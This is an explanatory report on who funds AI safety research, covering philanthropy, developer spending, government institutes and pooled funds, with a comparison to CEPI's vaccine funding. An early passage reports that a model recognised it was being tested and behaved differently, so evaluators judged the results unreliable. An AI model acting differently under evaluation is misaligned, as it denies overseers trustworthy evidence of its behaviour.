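# Private money and international public funding for AI safety

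## What does it mean for private money to replace public AI safety funding?

AI safety research is work to understand, measure or prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes testing, such as checking whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. It also includes engineering, such as developing training methods that make a model's behaviour more reliable, or monitoring that catches behaviour its operators never intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides technical research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, controlling those systems in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

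Much of AI safety is still unsolved. Some models can now recognise a test and behave differently in it. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model does what people intend. Designing better tests requires funding, and most of the money comes from AI companies and a few foundations. Governments also contribute, but they spend mainly at home and have put little into any shared international fund. One explanation is that they see no need to because private funders are already paying for the work. That could mean several different things.

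### Who does the research, and what counts as public money

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), fund in-house safety research from their own budgets. University groups and nonprofits do much of the rest, largely on grants. "Private funding" here means both company money and philanthropy, though a developer studying its own product has different reasons for paying than a foundation with nothing to sell.

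AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and do or fund safety research. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that some sit inside government departments and others are independent. Not all have "safety" in their names; Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of these institutes, formed in 2024. Kenya is the only African member. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has just finished its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to show its full capabilities.

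Work like that is international, but it needs no shared budget because each institute can pay its own staff. With a pooled fund, several contributors pay into one fund, which makes grants under common rules. The two are easy to confuse in surveys of what governments do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes indicators for whether a country has a national safety institute or research programme, whether its government has set aside money for safety research, and whether its institutions join international research or joint evaluations. A country could meet all of these without contributing to a pooled fund. A government that contributes nothing to one may therefore still be spending heavily at home, and the factors that keep a pooled fund small may not limit national budgets.

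### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when its benefits reach people who did not pay for it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It contrasts these with satellite networks, whose owners can exclude people who don't pay, and ocean fish stocks, which shrink as people use them. A published safety method looks like a public good, but the inputs to safety research do not, because a researcher or computing cluster busy on one project is unavailable for another.

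Public goods are prone to free riding, which means paying less for a good because others will provide it. In an invented example, a testing method would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five countries. Anyone could use it once it was published. The method is worth developing because the total benefit is $100 million, but a country that paid for it alone would lose $30 million. If all five paid $10 million, each would come out $10 million ahead. A country that expects the other four to go ahead without it would gain more by paying nothing. The others would pay $12.5 million each and still benefit, while it would keep its full $20 million. If enough countries reason this way, nobody develops the method.

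A government can get around this within its own country by taxing everyone. Wulfsohn (2016) pointed out in *Friendly AI as a global public good* that no such authority exists over countries.

An AI company might also expect to make $60 million from the method, perhaps because customers will not buy its product without it. The company would then pay the whole $50 million, publish the method, and still make a $10 million profit. The five countries would each gain $20 million without paying anything. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in the company's position a "privileged group": they have the means and the incentive to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to powerful states, but it also fits a rich enough company.

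A great deal hangs on that "perhaps". If customers do not care about safety, or cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the company stands to make much less and is back among the free riders. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this temptation for training data that makes models safer, which every developer would like some other developer to collect, and adds that the argument depends on how the safety of a product affects what consumers do. (Pandemic vaccines, the business of the funding coalition CEPI, lacked paying customers, which is why they make a useful comparison.)

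### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who thinks private money has replaced public money for AI safety may be making a *causal* claim that governments pool little because private funders already pay, a *functional* claim that private money does the job a public pooled fund would do, or an *evaluative* claim that the present arrangement is good enough. People switch between these claims, often within a paragraph, but the evidence for each is different.

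The causal claim is that private money crowds out public money, meaning that governments spend less on AI safety than they would have without it. In the five-country story, the countries paid nothing before the company arrived and nothing afterwards. An observer who saw only the later period might well conclude, wrongly, that the governments paid nothing because the company was paying. Supporting the causal claim requires some evidence that a government would have paid if the company had stayed away.

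Other possible explanations are that governments are free riding on each other or that they distrust each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) observe in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that AI research often crosses the lines between rival states, but that some people regard cooperation on AI with suspicion. Blomquist and colleagues give a reason for the suspicion: research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, might improve oversight but also help someone build a more powerful system. A government that worries about this may not want to pay for results that its competitors can read, whether or not private funders exist.

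Whether private money can do the job of public funding depends on the kind of good it pays for. Blomquist and colleagues borrow a standard distinction between these kinds. With a "single best-shot" good, one breakthrough serves everybody. A new way of proving that a system meets its specification might be an example, and who paid for it hardly matters, provided the result is published. With a "weakest link" good, everyone is only as safe as the least careful place, so basic testing and monitoring are needed wherever people build or use AI. Money that a developer spends at headquarters does little to provide them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute that would test locally developed models and study risks in the region, work that a frontier developer has no obvious commercial reason to take on. Other goods depend on aggregate effort, such as common standards for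 assessing safety, which many parties must contribute to and then comply with.

Even for best-shot research, private money may fund too little exploratory work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one should "strongly suspect" an undersupply because such work has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors, which is the usual argument for public research grants. This is a reasonable inference from the general economics of research, but it isn't based on measurements of what AI companies spend.

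For some safety research, it also matters who pays. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that scientists at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice wanted techniques that would let states check developers' safety claims. They asked for a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund this research so that it would be independent and credible. Since they included philanthropists, they did not object to private money as such. But checks that a developer funds on its own claims would not fully replace independently funded ones, even if the methods were identical.

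The claim that private money is good enough to replace public funding needs a standard for what counts as good enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues against the claim because investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and it holds that both public and private research spending should rise faster. Many of the contributors work in the field that would receive the money, so this view should be treated with some caution. Calling for more of both kinds of funding also leaves open how far one can replace the other.

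Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Ministers might cancel a planned contribution to a pool because developers already have large safety teams, even though those teams publish little and work mostly on problems specific to their own products. Private money would then have caused the public shortfall without doing the public job, and the result would not be good enough. In a second case, governments would never have agreed on a fund anyway, and foundations support exactly the projects it would have chosen, at the same modest scale. The functional claim is then true and the causal claim false, and the evaluative claim is also false if that scale was far below what the risks called for. In a third case, governments stay out of a pool because they distrust each other, and private funders neglect the work it would have done, but national institutes cover enough of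 it. Only the evaluative claim is then true, because the arrangement is good enough for reasons that have little to do with private money.

### Substitute, complement, bridge

Private money is a *substitute* for public money to the extent that it makes public money less needed, and a *complement* when it makes public money more useful or more likely. Developers tend to describe their money as a complement. When OpenAI joined the backers of The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, its vice-president of research Mia Glaese said in remarks carried by Computer Weekly that the support "complements our internal alignment work". This is OpenAI's description of its own gift, and it addresses how the fund relates to the company's research, not whether the gift made any government pay more.

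Under some funding rules, private contributions bring in public money instead of replacing it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers choose which safety projects to support and that government then tops up their contributions through quadratic financing. Under the usual formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. Public money therefore goes only to projects that more than one developer supports. The scheme needs defences against abuses such as developers agreeing to fund each other's projects or one developer posing as several.

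Private money can also be a *bridge*, paying for safety work until governments are ready to. Signs of this would be an agreed end date, a condition for handing over, or a public successor. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* may be an example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders set it up in October 2023, with a little over $10 million, to support independent research. It has since made two rounds of grants, and the Forum, an industry body, plans to spend the rest on narrowly scoped projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. That plan seems closer to spending down the fund than to handing over to a public one.

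The same grant can fall under any of these headings, depending on what the government does in response. Suppose a foundation pays for the first three years of a university safety group. If a ministry then takes over the salaries, the grant was a bridge. If the ministry decides that the group has enough funding and spends its money elsewhere, the grant was a substitute. If the group trains people whom a safety institute could not otherwise have hired, the grant was a complement.

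### The 2023 proposal for an international safety project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four possible international bodies, including an "AI Safety Project" to do technical research on an ambitious scale. It was modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the multinational fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, recruit leading researchers from around the world, and get access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. The paper makes its case for public money in a footnote, where it argues that AI safety is a public good and so "may be underfunded by default", and that the project would give contributors a place to pool their money. Its survey of international bodies listed none that already did this research, only British and American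 plans that might grow into something similar.

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, said that the project need not be intergovernmental, and expected risk-conscious governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it. The same year, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed something narrower in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted an expert panel like the one on climate change to assess evidence, while a network of safety institutes did the research. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the United Nations has set up a 40-member Scientific Panel on AI, which has released its first assessment. This is roughly the kind of panel they proposed, so it assesses research but does not fund it.

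Public money could also displace private effort. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the possibility that a joint project would discourage leading developers from doing their own safety research.

Ho and colleagues worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where their knowledge was most useful, and suggested dual appointments. Their other main worry was that developers might refuse to open their models to outsiders who could copy them. The access needed depends on the work. Researchers can design tests through an ordinary software interface, but interpretability requires a model's internal parameters, though not necessarily those of the newest model. Ho and colleagues left open whether the project would be the best way to do the research. The main obstacles they list are access to people and models, not a shortage of money. Frontier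 developers already have the people and models, so governments that raised the whole budget would still have needed the companies' cooperation.

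## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much?

Philanthropy is the largest source of AI safety money that outsiders can count, and most of it comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026. Britain's AISI has a planned budget of £60 million for the current financial year, not including a top-up that ministers announced in October. Funds that combine government money with other contributions hold a few tens of millions. Frontier developers may spend more than all of these on in-house research, but nobody outside the companies knows.

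These figures describe different kinds of money. A *committed* sum is one that a funder has promised or formally recommended, often for several years ahead. A *disbursed* sum has been paid out. A *planned* sum is a budget or target, and an *estimated* sum is calculated from partial records. The distinction matters a lot for the largest figure because Coefficient's recent grants cover several years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some of the "2026" money will therefore pay for work in 2028 and later.

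Coefficient Giving's figures in the table come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of the other philanthropic figures come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by Manifund, a platform that also makes grants. A dash stands for a year with no comparable figure.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In-house research** | | | |
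| Frontier developers | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| **Philanthropy** | | | |
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security, fieldbuilding) | $168m committed | $351m committed | over $1bn planned |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI resilience only) | – | none | $250m estimated |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | over $60m committed | $200m planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mostly AI) | $41m committed | $35m committed | $64m committed |
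| Macroscopic | – | $30m estimated | up to $100m planned, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | about $100m planned |
| Schmidt Sciences (AI safety only) | – | $10m committed | $20m estimated |
| **National governments and the EU** | | | |
| UK AISI (financial years from April) | – | £66m planned | £60m planned, plus part of a further £120m |
| US institute, now CAISI | $10m planned | – | – |
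| Canadian institute | about $36.5m planned, over five years | – | – |
| EU AI Office (safety evaluations) | – | about $10m planned, over several years | – |
| **Pooled funds** | | | |
| The Alignment Project | – | – | over £27m committed in total |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | over $10m in total since 2023, most of it disbursed in 2024 and 2025 | (same fund) | no new grants |

### Coefficient Giving's several totals

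Coefficient's main series covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). Commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. In August 2026 alone they came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of the growth comes from larger grants. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

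In March, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because creating new organisations takes so much of grantmakers' time. By September, the organisation expected to commit nearly three times its 2025 total. Projections from these numbers are uncertain, since even a well-informed forecast was far off after six months.

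By a narrower count in Berger's letter, technical AI safety research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. For research in the strict sense, $157 million is a better 2025 figure than $351 million.

Manifund gives a third figure for the same year, $409 million. It added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, with $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund. The second fund is not confined to AI, so the total probably includes some grants for other purposes. The total also leaves out some AI grants. Manifund infers that the lists are incomplete because Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is more than they show for the whole of the first fund.

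The lists also change after the fact. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

The public record lags much further behind for 2026. The two lists add up to about $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. Comparisons between years should therefore use a single series, and the most consistent one available is $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion.

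Even that series is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's overall budget. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview, describes Coefficient as on track to give away $2 billion across all causes this year. About half of this is for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity would take the total past $2 billion, before any giving to other causes. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure includes promises for later years and the $2 billion mostly doesn't, but this is a guess.

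### The other foundations

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the newest of the big funders, and its safety spending is the easiest to overcount. In March 2026 it announced $1 billion in grants over the following year. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Klein, 2026) lists the purposes as health and life sciences, "AI resilience", help for workers displaced by AI, and children's mental health. Only the resilience programme bears directly on AI safety. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and Manifund estimated from this a total of $250 million for the year.

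AI safety research may get much less than that, because the resilience programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation had published no list of the grants by 1 November. Manifund cites September reporting by Inside Philanthropy that the Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million.

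Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so the money it directs belongs to other people. It directed over $60 million in 2025. A higher figure of $75 million, from one of its job adverts, covers all its causes, not just AI. Longview also listed a target of $200 million for 2026 on a hiring page it has since taken down.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for private donors. Until 2026 its only donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its total then rose from $35 million to $64 million. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn gave $34.1 million, about as much as the whole fund gave the year before, and Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, gave the other $29.0 million. Adding the fund's total to Coefficient's may not count any dollar twice, but it makes the field look less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune than it is.

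The figures for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, which has British and Swedish arms, are less precise measures of funding for AI safety research. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it supports, including animal welfare and work on democracy. Astralis pools donations from more than a dozen private donors. It granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and by August it had raised over $60 million of the $100 million it wanted for 2026. Much of its money supports policy work and local expertise in Asia and Europe rather than laboratory research.

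Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a much smaller funder of AI safety, but its grants are closer to research in the strict sense. It gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. Manifund's figure of $20 million for 2026 is an estimate, because the foundation had not named any winners from that year's three calls for proposals by November.

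### One dollar, two funders

Manifund's full list, which includes several smaller funders, adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because some funders on the list give money to others on it.

A list of funders can count the same money twice. This could happen with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety. Coefficient gave it $25.6 million in 2025 as general support for three years. In 2026 BlueDot began making grants of its own on a large scale, and it had given out about $9 million by the start of November. If BlueDot grants $20,000 of Coefficient's money to a software engineer who wants to move into safety research, the list would record it under Coefficient in 2025 and under BlueDot in 2026, although the engineer receives it only once.

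Simply subtracting BlueDot's grants would not correct for this, because BlueDot has raised $71 million altogether, some of it perhaps from donors who appear nowhere else on the list, and Coefficient's grant also pays for staff and courses. The error is small here, since Manifund expects BlueDot to give about $11 million in 2026, less than 1% of the combined total. Manifund thinks the overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right for comparing philanthropy with government. They matter more for measuring growth, because new intermediaries can raise the total without adding any new money.

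### What governments spend

Britain has the clearest public figures. In October 2025, the science and technology department, DSIT (2025), published research plans that gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A footnote describes the later sums as enough "to maintain current operations". On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million without specifying a period. If AISI spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

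It is hard to tell how much of this pays for research. DSIT records the institute's whole budget as research and development, although much of the institute's work is testing models. HM Treasury says the new money supports "testing and research" but does not give separate amounts. The two also overlap, because developing a good test takes research. Funding for outside researchers is easier to identify. A UK government press release describes a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, and the institute also runs The Alignment Project.

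Companies are also contributing in kind. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. The Treasury package also includes a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, which will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Adding such credits to cash budgets at face value would be a mistake, because they cannot be used for salaries and probably cost the companies less than the stated price to supply.

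The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor received about $10 million in 2024. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate annual spending bill. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies covered by that bill, of which an institute of CAISI's size would account for a tiny share.

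Some American public money does go to research. AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, works with CAISI and offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Because AI Forge is separate from CAISI, CAISI's budget would be a poor measure of what the US government spends on AI safety research.

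The figures for Canada and the EU are start-up or project money, not current annual budgets. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with the equivalent of about $36.5 million for five years, or roughly $7 million a year. The roughly $10 million in the table for the EU is for safety evaluations. The EU's AI Office mainly enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so counting its enforcement staff's salaries as research funding would inflate the European figure.

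### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

According to some accounts of the field, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. Several other countries set up institutes soon afterwards. The claim is plausible for newly announced money, but it depends heavily on counting a multi-year public budget in full in the year it was announced, while counting philanthropy grant by grant from incomplete public lists.

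The 2025 figures allow a fairly severe test. Take AISI's £66 million, which is about $86 million at a round $1.30 to the pound. Then add the following programmes in full, as though governments had spent every multi-year sum in that single year:

- $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's research agency ARIA
- $36.5 million for the Canadian institute and about $20 million for the Australian one
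- $20 million for a National Science Foundation programme
- about $10 million each for the American institute, a DARPA programme and the EU's evaluations.

The result is about $266 million, which greatly overstates what these governments spent in 2025. Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year. The same calculation for 2026, with AISI's £60 million and the entire £120 million top-up, gives about $414 million, while Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion.

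Philanthropy was ahead of governments in 2025 and is further ahead in 2026, at least on the budgets that are easy to identify. The comparison leaves out China, Japan and other countries with their own programmes, as well as ordinary science grants that happen to support safety work. Setting Coefficient's $157 million for technical research against the $266 million in public money would put governments ahead, but that compares one funder's narrow total for a single year with a broad count of several years' public funding.

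### Pooled funds

Pooled funds are the smallest of the three groups that outsiders can count. The Alignment Project has £27 million (about $35 million), but Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer gave, so the share that came from public money is unknown. The Frontier Model Forum's privately financed fund announced its latest grants in December 2025. ARIA also joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders in a 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, offering up to $10 million in total.

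Together these come to about $55 million over several years, and only part of that is public. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026 and lets several private donors share one panel of evaluators, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, more than The Alignment Project's stated total. This suggests that pooling is practical for this kind of research and that something else keeps public pooled funds small.

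### Why nobody knows what the developers spend

No frontier developer publishes its total spending on in-house safety research. To do so, a company would first have to decide what to count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, was once a safety research topic and is now a routine step in building a commercial chatbot. A company could count the salaries and computing it requires as safety, product development or some of each. Security is also hard to classify, because protecting a model from theft both prevents misuse and protects the company's valuable property.

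Computing power makes spending on safety research even harder to measure. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was unusually specific, but OpenAI had not disclosed the total, so outsiders could not calculate its value in dollars. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

The usual workaround is to estimate spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by the average cost of employing one, then adding an amount for computing. Counting the staff takes judgement because many engineers work on safety for only part of their time. The average cost is even harder to estimate. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that people working on safety at big AI companies "could earn millions of dollars a year", so the average could fall anywhere within a very wide range.

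The method is more useful for estimating how many safety researchers developers would need to match philanthropic spending. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, the developers would together need about 350 to match Coefficient's commitments in 2025 and about 1,000 to match its plan for 2026. At $3 million each, they would need about 120 and 330, and including computing costs would lower these numbers further. Several large companies could plausibly employ that many people, so in-house spending may well rival or exceed philanthropy. Headcounts cannot support a much stronger conclusion. In particular, they cannot be used to rank developers by spending, because each company decides for itself what counts as "safety".

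### The forecast of new AI wealth

Philanthropy may soon have far more to spend. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, published what she called napkin maths on the charitable wealth tied up in two AI companies. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added together three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which is worth about $220 billion at a company valuation of $850 billion.
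- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, that comes to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees might have about $60 billion in charitable accounts, partly thanks to a generous company matching scheme.

The total is about $370 billion. If the donors gave away 10% of it each year, that would be $37 billion a year. Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" when he spoke to Smith, compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, and said it is less than 10% of all American giving. The forecast covers every cause, from malaria to the arts, and no one has a reliable estimate of the share that would go to AI safety.

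It also depends on both companies going public, which Smith's September article described as planned for later in the year. Until then, most of this wealth is on paper. In a public discussion published in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called the overall size reasonable but stressed that it rests on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies". TNW adds that a fall in those valuations would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of the companies' systems.

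The 10% spending rate is just as uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the same discussion, said that even the wealthy have tended to give a steady 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would produce between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year. Reich worried that new donors would leave their money in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that the industry reports something like this, but objected that many accounts could still be paying out nothing. Ransohoff, by contrast, calculates that annual spending could approach $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year.

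Even a small share of the central forecast would be large for this field. One per cent of $40 billion a year is $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Five per cent would be $2 billion. Grantmakers might struggle to spend that much well, at least at first. Coefficient Giving says staff time is already the main limit on its work.

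## Why did pandemic vaccines need public money, and is AI safety different?

Vaccines against diseases that may never spread have a *missing market*, meaning that they are worth having but no buyer will pay enough for a firm to develop them. Governments and foundations created CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, to pay for them. AI developers already have paying customers who want products that work, which gives the developers a business reason to fund some safety research, but not all of it.

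### A product nobody may ever buy

A firm has to pay for most of a vaccine's development before it knows whether the vaccine works. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* gives a minimum cost of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion for taking a set of epidemic vaccines through phase 2a, the early human trials that check safety and immune response. Trials that test whether a vaccine prevents disease come later and usually need an outbreak, which is one reason *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* calls testing difficult. In Uganda in 2022, vaccine doses against the Sudan strain of Ebola arrived in a record 78 days, but the outbreak ended before anyone could find out whether they worked.

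The Ugandan case comes from STAT's *How small vaccine stockpiles can stop outbreaks of infectious disease* (2023), by the then head of Gavi, which supplies vaccines to lower-income countries. He wrote that even thousands of doses "do not make a market". A manufacturer would have to go through the whole regulatory process to sell very little, and governments are reluctant to buy doses they may never use. Companies normally recover the cost of drug research through the high prices that patents allow. *Offering patients more* points out that this doesn't work when patients are few or poor, or when nobody can predict the market.

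Suppose a vaccine costs $100 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 5% chance of an outbreak that creates sales, which would bring the firm a profit of $1 billion before subtracting the development cost. The firm therefore has a 2.5% chance of earning anything, and its expected profit before that cost is $25 million. No firm would spend $100 million to get that. Spreading the risk across many vaccines would not help, because a firm that developed 40 would spend $4 billion and could expect to sell one, earning $1 billion.

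The vaccine may still be well worth developing. If it would prevent $20 billion of harm in an outbreak, the expected benefit is $500 million, five times the cost. Real outbreaks can do more damage. *Offering patients more* cites an estimate of $54 billion for SARS in 2003, which killed about 800 people, and the public sector bore most of that cost. Long-run averages are much less certain. The same article puts the cost of pandemics at $60 billion a year, while CEPI (2026), in a fundraising announcement, cites estimates of more than $700 billion.

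The firm cannot count on the $1 billion either, because buyers push for low prices in an emergency. During the current Ebola outbreak in Congo, Doctors Without Borders said that vaccine prices should "reflect manufacturing costs plus a reasonable profit margin", according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). Such a price is humane for a poor region during an epidemic, but it may not cover the cost of the earlier research, let alone the research on the 39 vaccines that never sold. If the firm expects to make $200 million instead of $1 billion, its expected profit falls to $5 million.

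Canada's defence department put $7 million into the first Ebola vaccine when Western governments feared that someone would turn the virus into a weapon. It then left the research idle from 2004 because no company wanted it, according to Down To Earth's *Ebola and the politics of vaccines*. The vaccine reached large trials only after the West African outbreak of 2014–16, which killed more than 11,000 people, had made it urgent. By then the drug company Merck had taken it on. Public money had paid for the early science, but nobody had been willing to pay for developing a promising candidate into a finished product.

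### COVID-19 and advance purchase

Once an outbreak has begun, only the technical risk remains, so the expected profit in the example rises to $500 million and the $100 million investment becomes attractive. COVID-19 had roughly this effect. Demand for billions of doses made vaccines profitable, according to the STAT article, although the same companies had seen little reason to prepare for smaller outbreaks.

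Most of the buyers were governments. Before trials had shown which vaccines worked, many of them signed *advance purchase agreements*, which committed them to buying doses. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, on delivery and only if regulators allowed its use. The companies still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail, but if it was allowed, the government had to pay for the doses even if nobody wanted them. Fixing the price in advance also protected the companies from later pressure to lower it. Other agreements included upfront payments so that manufacturers could expand production during trials.

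Buyers can do the same before an outbreak. To break even, the example vaccine would need a stockpile order that brings the firm $150 million in profit if the vaccine works. At a 50% chance of success, the order adds $75 million to the firm's expected profit, which together with the $25 million from possible outbreak sales covers the development cost. A $75 million grant would also let the firm break even, but the funder would lose that money if the vaccine failed. Gavi tried advance purchase on a small scale in January 2016, when it paid Merck $5 million to commit to seeking a licence for its Ebola vaccine and keeping 300,000 doses available.

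COVID-19 vaccines received public money. Much of it came as orders rather than research grants, and most of it came after the pandemic had started.

### CEPI's founders and funders

CEPI funds vaccines before anyone has ordered them. Four expert reviews of the response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak prompted its creation. According to *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance*, the reviewers regretted that no vaccine was available when the epidemic began and that Merck and GSK shelved two vaccines as it ended. The governments of India and Norway, the Gates Foundation, the British medical research charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded CEPI after discussions at the Forum's 2016 Davos meeting.

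It launched at Davos a year later with $460 million of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years. The plan was to have two vaccine candidates each for MERS, Lassa and Nipah ready before an epidemic. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* explains that this meant taking candidates to the end of phase 2a, so that only the later trials would remain when an outbreak came. The launch announcement by CEPI (2017) gave these contributions:

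| Contributor | Amount | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $125m over five years | 27% |
| Norway | about $120m over five years | 26% |
| Gates Foundation | $100m over five years | 22% |
| Wellcome | $100m over five years | 22% |
| Germany | about $10.6m for 2017 only | 2% |

The two foundations together supplied about 44%. This slightly overstates their share because Germany's figure covers one year and the others cover five. If Germany had given the same amount in each of the five years, the foundations' share would have been about 40%. The World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017) mentions promises of $700 million in total, and the foundations' $200 million would be 29% of that. On any of these counts, foundations contributed a large amount alongside governments from the start.

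Foundations have paid for work without a market in both fields, which weakens any simple contrast between publicly funded vaccines and privately funded AI safety. The more striking difference is that governments joined the foundations at CEPI on a large scale. CEPI launched with $460 million, about 13 times what The Alignment Project has raised so far.

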